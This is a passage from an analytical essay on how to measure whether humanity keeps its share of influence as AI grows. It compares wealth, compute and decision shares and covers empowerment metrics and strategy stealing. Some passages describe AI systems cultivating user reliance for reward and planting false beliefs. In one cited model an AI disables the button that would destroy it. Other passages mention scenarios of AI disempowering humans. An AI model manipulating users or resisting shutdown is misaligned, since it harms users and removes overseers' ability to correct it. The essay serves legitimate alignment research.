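| Decisions | Only if each decision belongs to one party | Only if the decisions matter equally | No: paying a manager transfers decisions |
| Land and compute multiplied | No | Only if the formula matches how the two work together | Only if the price happens to match the formula |

### The case for wealth

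One argument for judging by wealth is that money buys whatever gives influence, courts protect what it buys, and owners decide what their property does. If so, a party with 90% of the wealth could get 90% of whatever turns out to matter, even though nobody knows yet what that will be.

Votes and public offices are the obvious exceptions to the claim that wealth can buy other kinds of influence. Someone who defends wealth as the measure can reply that humans already hold all of those, so leaving them out understates humanity's influence. Things that AI systems have and won't sell are a bigger problem for the measure. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that new forms of capital will include ownership of minds and AI systems as well as compute, and an AI that owned itself might refuse to sell at any price.

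Whether courts will keep enforcing human property rights matters most. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the opening post of a series called Classical Liberal AGI, argues that AI will outcompete people economically, so humanity's entire stake depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. It proposes giving AI systems a reason to work within those rules, possibly by letting them own part of the economy. Suppose property law has a 50% chance of surviving if humans own everything and a 90% chance if AI systems own a fifth, and humans end up with nothing if it fails. Giving up a fifth would then raise humanity's expected share from 50% to 72%, even though it would lower its share of wealth today from 100% to 80%.

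Trammell and Ho think no law of nature prevents institutions from continuing to support people whose work nobody needs. If a rich citizen cheats on taxes today, other taxpayers in effect organise against that person by funding the legal system that makes the cheat pay. Anyone who stopped contributing would face the same treatment. Trammell and Ho also understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

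Ownership may also bring less control than the argument assumes. *Keeping capital is the challenge* lists three things that have let ordinary people profit from investing: capital tends to gain value, investors know enough to choose well, and the law protects them if someone steals their shares or denies them their votes. Millidge points out that a saver may be able to invest in start-ups only through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund. Each middleman takes a cut, and the saver has no control over the start-ups.

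If three middlemen each keep a tenth of the gains that reach them, the saver gets 73%. Humanity as a whole loses nothing as long as the middlemen are human. If AI systems owned the middlemen's businesses and kept their cut, losing that 27% of the gains would halve humanity's share in about four doublings of the economy.

### The case for compute

In Restrepo's model, compute eventually performs nearly all work, and growth comes from adding more compute. Someone who accepts the model can argue that the party with the most compute will produce the most, whatever its land is worth today.

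Strategy stealing itself may supply a better argument. Christiano imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, and taking account of the same facts about how to gain influence, rather than watching the rival and copying each move. (Wei Dai suggests calling this "strategy matching".) Searching for a strategy takes compute. If the AI side searches with 700 units of compute and all humans together have 300, no human group can run the same search, however much land it owns.

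Humans might not need to find their own strategy, since copying a good idea usually takes less work than coming up with it. But Wei Dai worries that an aligned AI might be unable to observe or understand some strategies, for example because it serves the short-term wishes of people who can't understand them either. Humans would then have to find their own strategy, and the shortage of compute would matter.

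A count of chips leaves out software efficiency. If human programs need half as much compute for the same job, the humans' 300 units do the work of 600, and their share of useful compute is 46% instead of 30%. But those programs may be twice as efficient at chemistry and no better at persuasion, so correcting for software requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of work.

Chips also wear out. If 15% of them fail each year and nobody will sell the AI side new ones, its 700 units shrink to about 311 in five years, roughly what humans have. A large compute share today is therefore worth much less to a party that can't buy or build replacements. Whether it can replace them depends on its money, energy and factories, which a compute share doesn't measure.

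The hardest part of measuring influence by compute is deciding whose compute it is. If it belongs to whoever owns the chips, the human share can't fall as long as the law stops AI systems from owning them. Assigning compute to whoever directs its use avoids this problem, but then we would be measuring decisions about compute.

### The case for decisions

On one view, wealth and compute matter only because they let their holders make choices, so a test of alignment should count those choices rather than the assets. The same factory can make tractors or tanks, and whoever chooses between them affects the world more than someone who only owns the factory.

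Choices have no natural unit. Suppose a person approves a budget of $1 million and an AI spends it in 1,000 purchases. The person has made one decision out of 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the person approves ten budgets of $100,000 each, the share rises to about 1%, even if the AI buys the same things.

Information theory offers a partial answer. Choosing one of 1,024 equally open options takes 10 *bits*, and so do ten yes-or-no choices, so splitting a decision into smaller ones no longer changes the total. But bits don't measure the stakes. Picking wallpaper from 1,024 patterns would count ten times as much as deciding whether to go to war, so we would still need to weight choices by their stakes.

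It may also be unclear who made a choice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. In his model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change how much they rely on the AI:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, someone who starts out ignoring the AI follows it 52% of the time after seven rounds. The person carries out every action, so humans' share is 100% if we count who acted, but about half if we count whose idea it was. Oberman leaves out people who learn from the advice and then make their own plan, which is probably a common way to use advice.

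A defender of decision share could answer that a rough count still reveals a trend. If an auditor uses the same list of decisions every year, a badly chosen list distorts every year's count in much the same way. This argument is reasonable while the decisions stay the same. It works less well if AI systems start making millions of small choices that nobody used to make, because the auditor must either change the list to include them or ignore most of what the AI systems do.

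### Rules for using several measures

People who can't agree on one measure could use several and reach a verdict only when they all agree. Oberman formalizes this idea by comparing the sets of futures a person can bring about in two situations. If one set contains the other, the person has at least as much power in the situation with the larger set, by every measure that never falls when the set grows. Someone who is rich but housebound can do things that someone poor but mobile can't, and vice versa, so neither set contains the other and ranking the two people requires a further input, such as a goal.

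In the two-resource example, every weighted sum shows a loss if humans' shares of land and compute both fall below 90%. If humans hold 95% of the land and 30% of the compute, the result depends on the weights, so a rule that requires all measures to agree gives no verdict. Verdicts under this rule are hard to dispute, but they may be rare. Adding a measure can only remove verdicts, so a government that wanted to avoid a finding of loss could propose another measure.

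A more cautious rule would judge by humanity's lowest share, here the 30% of compute. This makes sense if a rival can choose which resource to compete over, or if a shortage of one resource makes the others useless. But the AI side's lowest share has also fallen, from 10% to 5%, because it sold half its land. Both sides therefore appear to have lost, which can't happen when they divide a fixed total. The lowest share also depends on how finely we divide the categories. If humans owned every phone and hardly any data centres, treating the two as separate resources would lower the lowest share further. The rule is probably more useful for showing people where to look than for deciding whether alignment has succeeded.

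The remaining way to combine measures is to fit the weights to past outcomes. This worked for military disputes, but humans and unaligned AI systems have no comparable record of contests. Even a long record might not determine the weights, because every set of weights fits equally well while humans hold 90% of both resources. Only contests between parties with different mixtures of resources can show which weights are right, and humans might lose something irreplaceable in the first few. Contests among people could provide weights sooner, but those weights would come from a world in which people did most of the work.

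### Measuring what people can achieve

These rules all compare humanity with AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead measures people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. It proposes that an AI increase this measure, but an outside observer could also use it to judge how people are doing.

The calculation starts with one person and one goal, such as "there is rice in my field". A model of the world predicts how the person would act if they had that goal, and how other people and the AI would behave. These predictions give C, the chance that the person reaches the goal, reduced for any delay. The AI doesn't need to know what the person actually wants, because the metric covers every goal on a list of goals people might have.

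One person's power combines these chances:

I = log₂(sum of C^ζ over all the goals)

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of axioms. The exponent ζ must be greater than one, which rewards reliability, and they suggest ζ = 2. Ignoring delays, someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, the sum would be 8 × (½)² = 2, and they would have log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

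To combine people, they use

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all the people)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total number of bits is the same but the score falls to 0.9. Taking away one person's last bit can be impossible to make up for. With ξ = 3, raising seven other people from 1 bit each to any level whatever would not be enough.

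The long-term score adds up present and future power in a similar way:

L = −log₂(average over possible futures of (sum over time of γ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ)

Here γ discounts later times, η penalises power that swings from high to low, and ρ penalises uncertainty. If η and ρ are both 1, then for a single moment a guaranteed P of 2 scores 2, while an even chance of 4 or 0 scores only 0.9. An AI following this metric would therefore avoid gambling with people's options, even when the average number of bits is the same.

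The formula doesn't include AI systems' own power. An AI may do research and share all of it with people, but if only the AI can understand some of the results, it gains more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when people are gaining power too. An AI that gets in people's way lowers the score, because people then reach fewer goals. The score doesn't change if an AI could get in their way but isn't expected to.

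That last feature is the main difference from Oberman, who measures what a person can guarantee whatever the AI says. He counts the AI's ability to interfere even if it never interferes. Suppose people can have wheat or rice because their AI farm managers reliably grow what they ask for. Under Heitzig and Potham's metric, both choices count. If we extended Oberman's worst-case test from advisers to managers, neither would count unless people could make the managers comply. Anyone who trusts their forecast of how AI systems will behave has good reason to measure the expected outcome. But if we want to find out whether those systems are aligned, we assume much of the answer by using a metric that takes their good behaviour for granted.

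Choosing which goals to list also reintroduces weights. Someone who can have wheat or rice has 1 bit, and loses all of it if rice becomes unavailable. If the list distinguishes four kinds of wheat, the same person has log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits and loses only 0.3. Heitzig and Potham warn that choosing the goals and the model's level of detail for convenience could lead to wishful thinking.

Changes in population also complicate comparisons between years. If the population doubles and everyone has the same options as before, P falls by 1 bit, because the sum inside the logarithm doubles. An auditor would have to correct for this before calling a fall in P disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham expect large applications to run into population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with comparing worlds with different numbers of people.

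Using the metric as both the AI's goal and the test of its success would be risky. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate and so raised their measured power. In one of their simple models, the AI usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing the AI would permanently reduce what the person could do. They also mention using the metric as a constraint that long-term power must never fall below its starting level. This is close to asking whether humanity has kept its share, except that it tracks the level of power rather than the share, and they note that possibly no course of action would satisfy it. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a learning experiment in a gridworld, a small simulated world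 made of squares that is far simpler than an economy.

### Three worlds under every rule

In each of three worlds, humans start with 90% of the land and 90% of the compute, and they direct what they own. They end up as follows:

- Much land, little compute: humans own and direct 95% of the land and 30% of the compute, as in the two-resource example.
- Full ownership, AI direction: humans own everything, but AI managers direct 90% of the land and 90% of the compute.
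- Small share of a larger total: humans own and direct 9% of each. Compute has grown a thousandfold, so they have a hundred times as much as before, but they have 9 units of land instead of 90.

| Rule | Much land, little compute | Full ownership, AI direction | Small share of a larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth share | Lost, unless a unit of land costs at least 120 units of compute | Gained (100%) | Lost (9%) |
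| Compute share, by ownership | Lost (30%) | Gained (100%) | Lost (9%) |
| Compute share, by direction | Lost (30%) | Lost (10%) | Lost (9%) |
| Decision share, by who chose | Depends on how much each choice counts | Lost (10%) | Lost (9%) |
| Decision share, by who could block or reverse | Depends on how much each choice counts | Gained (100%), if people really can take back control | Lost (9%) |
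| Verdict only if all the share measures agree | None | None | Lost |
| Lowest share | Lost (30%) | Lost (10%) | Lost (9%) |
| Weights fitted to past outcomes | Lost, unless land gets at least 12/13 of the weight | Lost, unless ownership gets at least 8/9 of the weight | Lost, whatever the weights |
| What people can achieve | Gained, unless AI systems obstruct people | Depends on whether managers do as people ask | Gained for goals that need compute, probably lost for goals that need land |

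(The decision shares of 10% and 9% assume that decisions are spread evenly over the land and compute.)

The share measures agree only about the case where humanity keeps a small share of a larger total, and in that case people may be able to do far more than before. Someone who cares about medicine, food and free time could reasonably call this success, while someone who cares about who decides what happens to distant galaxies could call it a disaster. Measuring land and compute better wouldn't settle that disagreement.

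### How humanity lost or kept its share

Suppose everyone accepts that humanity's share has fallen from 90% to 60%. The AI systems might have stolen the difference, or people might have sold it, given it away or spent it.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority without violence and without AI systems subverting the law. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that this need not be bad. Many aristocrats gained personally from industry even as their class lost its dominance, and some became industrialists. People might come to see AI systems, like their children, as deserving a share of the future. Another commenter asks whether this amounts to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether someone who accepts it would also give away all their possessions.

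The disagreement is about what people should want. If people sincerely decided to give a fifth of their wealth to AI systems, and every AI involved did exactly what its users asked, humanity's share would still fall from 90% to 72%.

People could also lose their share by saving too little. Trammell and Ho worry that recipients of a universal basic income might spend nearly all of it, because they are used to being able to earn a living and rely on the state to look after them. An obedient AI would help them spend it. Their share would then fall because of their habits, and a better-aligned AI might at most have warned them.

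Willing delegation is harder to judge, because AI systems can influence how willing people are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values. Users appeared to follow some of these scripts word for word, and some users treated the AI as an authority. In user feedback data, signs of possible disempowerment became more common over time, though the study couldn't establish why.

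Oberman shows how training could produce such reliance. In his model, an AI that is rewarded for approval in each round may get more reward by making the user depend on it, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The user may feel equally free in both. So a count of voluntary handovers can't distinguish people who chose to delegate from people whom an AI had trained to do so.

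Sales raise a similar problem. A commenter on Millidge's essay notes that people sometimes accept bad deals and can be persuaded to change their minds, so an AI that is good at dealing with people could get more from them than today's economy would suggest. The seller's signature on a contract doesn't show that the trade was fair.

In principle, we could separate the effect of people's own choices from that of misaligned AI by asking what humanity's share would have been with the same people and better AI. Suppose people's own sales, gifts and spending would have reduced their share from 90% to 70% even if every AI had done what its users wanted. If the actual share is 60%, misaligned AI accounts for the other ten points. In practice, better AI would also change people's choices, because users would delegate less to an AI that didn't cultivate reliance. Some of the twenty points attributed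 to free choice may therefore be due to misaligned AI.

The opposite mistake is to treat a share that the law protects as evidence that AI is aligned. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI systems may come to control a large part of the economy while humans keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If AI systems also can't own property, humans will have 100% of the votes and 100% of the wealth whether those systems are loyal or would take everything if they could. If a legislature then let AI systems keep their earnings, humanity's share of wealth could start to fall without any change in the systems' aims.

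### Testing the AI systems instead

Christiano's aim is narrower than keeping humanity's share, and it avoids some of these problems. He wants AI that is compatible with strategy stealing, so that people who use it can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI could. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user should at least find a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals. If people who have such an AI give away their money, that doesn't show that the AI failed.

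In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden groups the ways strategy stealing can fail. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals whose success is easy to check. Threats and free-riding can also make the argument fail, since the real world isn't a contest over a fixed total. And people want things besides long-term influence, such as staying alive. An AI developer can do more about the first problem than about the others.

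That is the problem Evan Hubinger takes up in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). He would test whether a system, or the method that trains it, is about equally good at pursuing each goal that people might give it. Goals differ in difficulty, so he needs a common scale. He compares the system with a *quantilizer*, which ranks the possible actions by how well they serve a goal and then picks at random from the top fraction q:

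optimisation power = −log₂(q)

where q is the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the system. A system that matches a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal. Hubinger calls a system compatible with strategy stealing if this number varies little across the goals that people might actually want to pursue.

His example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose the AI has 20 bits for making money, which is roughly like picking the best of a million random actions, and 5 bits for improving the world, which is like picking the best of 32. Pichai might give it more and more resources because it earns so much, or because competition forces him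 to. His other values would then gradually lose out.

Humans could own everything throughout this story, and the AI follows every instruction. None of the measures of humanity's share would necessarily change, because some human values lose out to other human values. Hubinger's test would detect the problem, since 20 and 5 are far apart.

The test measures only how evenly a system can pursue different goals, so it needs a separate check of how strong the system is. A system with 2 bits for every goal would pass perfectly but lose to any capable rival. The scores also depend on how likely each action is before the actions are ranked. Hubinger suggests a *universal prior*, which gives more weight to simpler policies. A commenter objects that if someone in a very simple universe wrote a policy in a prominent place, the policy would count as simple even if its code filled trillions of pages.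 Another commenter suggests correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agrees.

Passing the test wouldn't guarantee a good future either. Wei Dai notices that people use "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims, and thinks they need separate names. The first is that humans can gain as much flexible influence as a similarly sized AI side. The second adds that, given the universe and human values, gaining this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Christiano's definition covers only the first claim, but he also spoke of using the assumption to argue that an AI would produce an "OK outcome".

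He gives an example in which they diverge. The most effective way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of computer programs that suffer. If unaligned AI systems did this and humans refused, humans would lose part of their share. If humans copied the strategy, they might keep all 99%, but they would cause most of the suffering.
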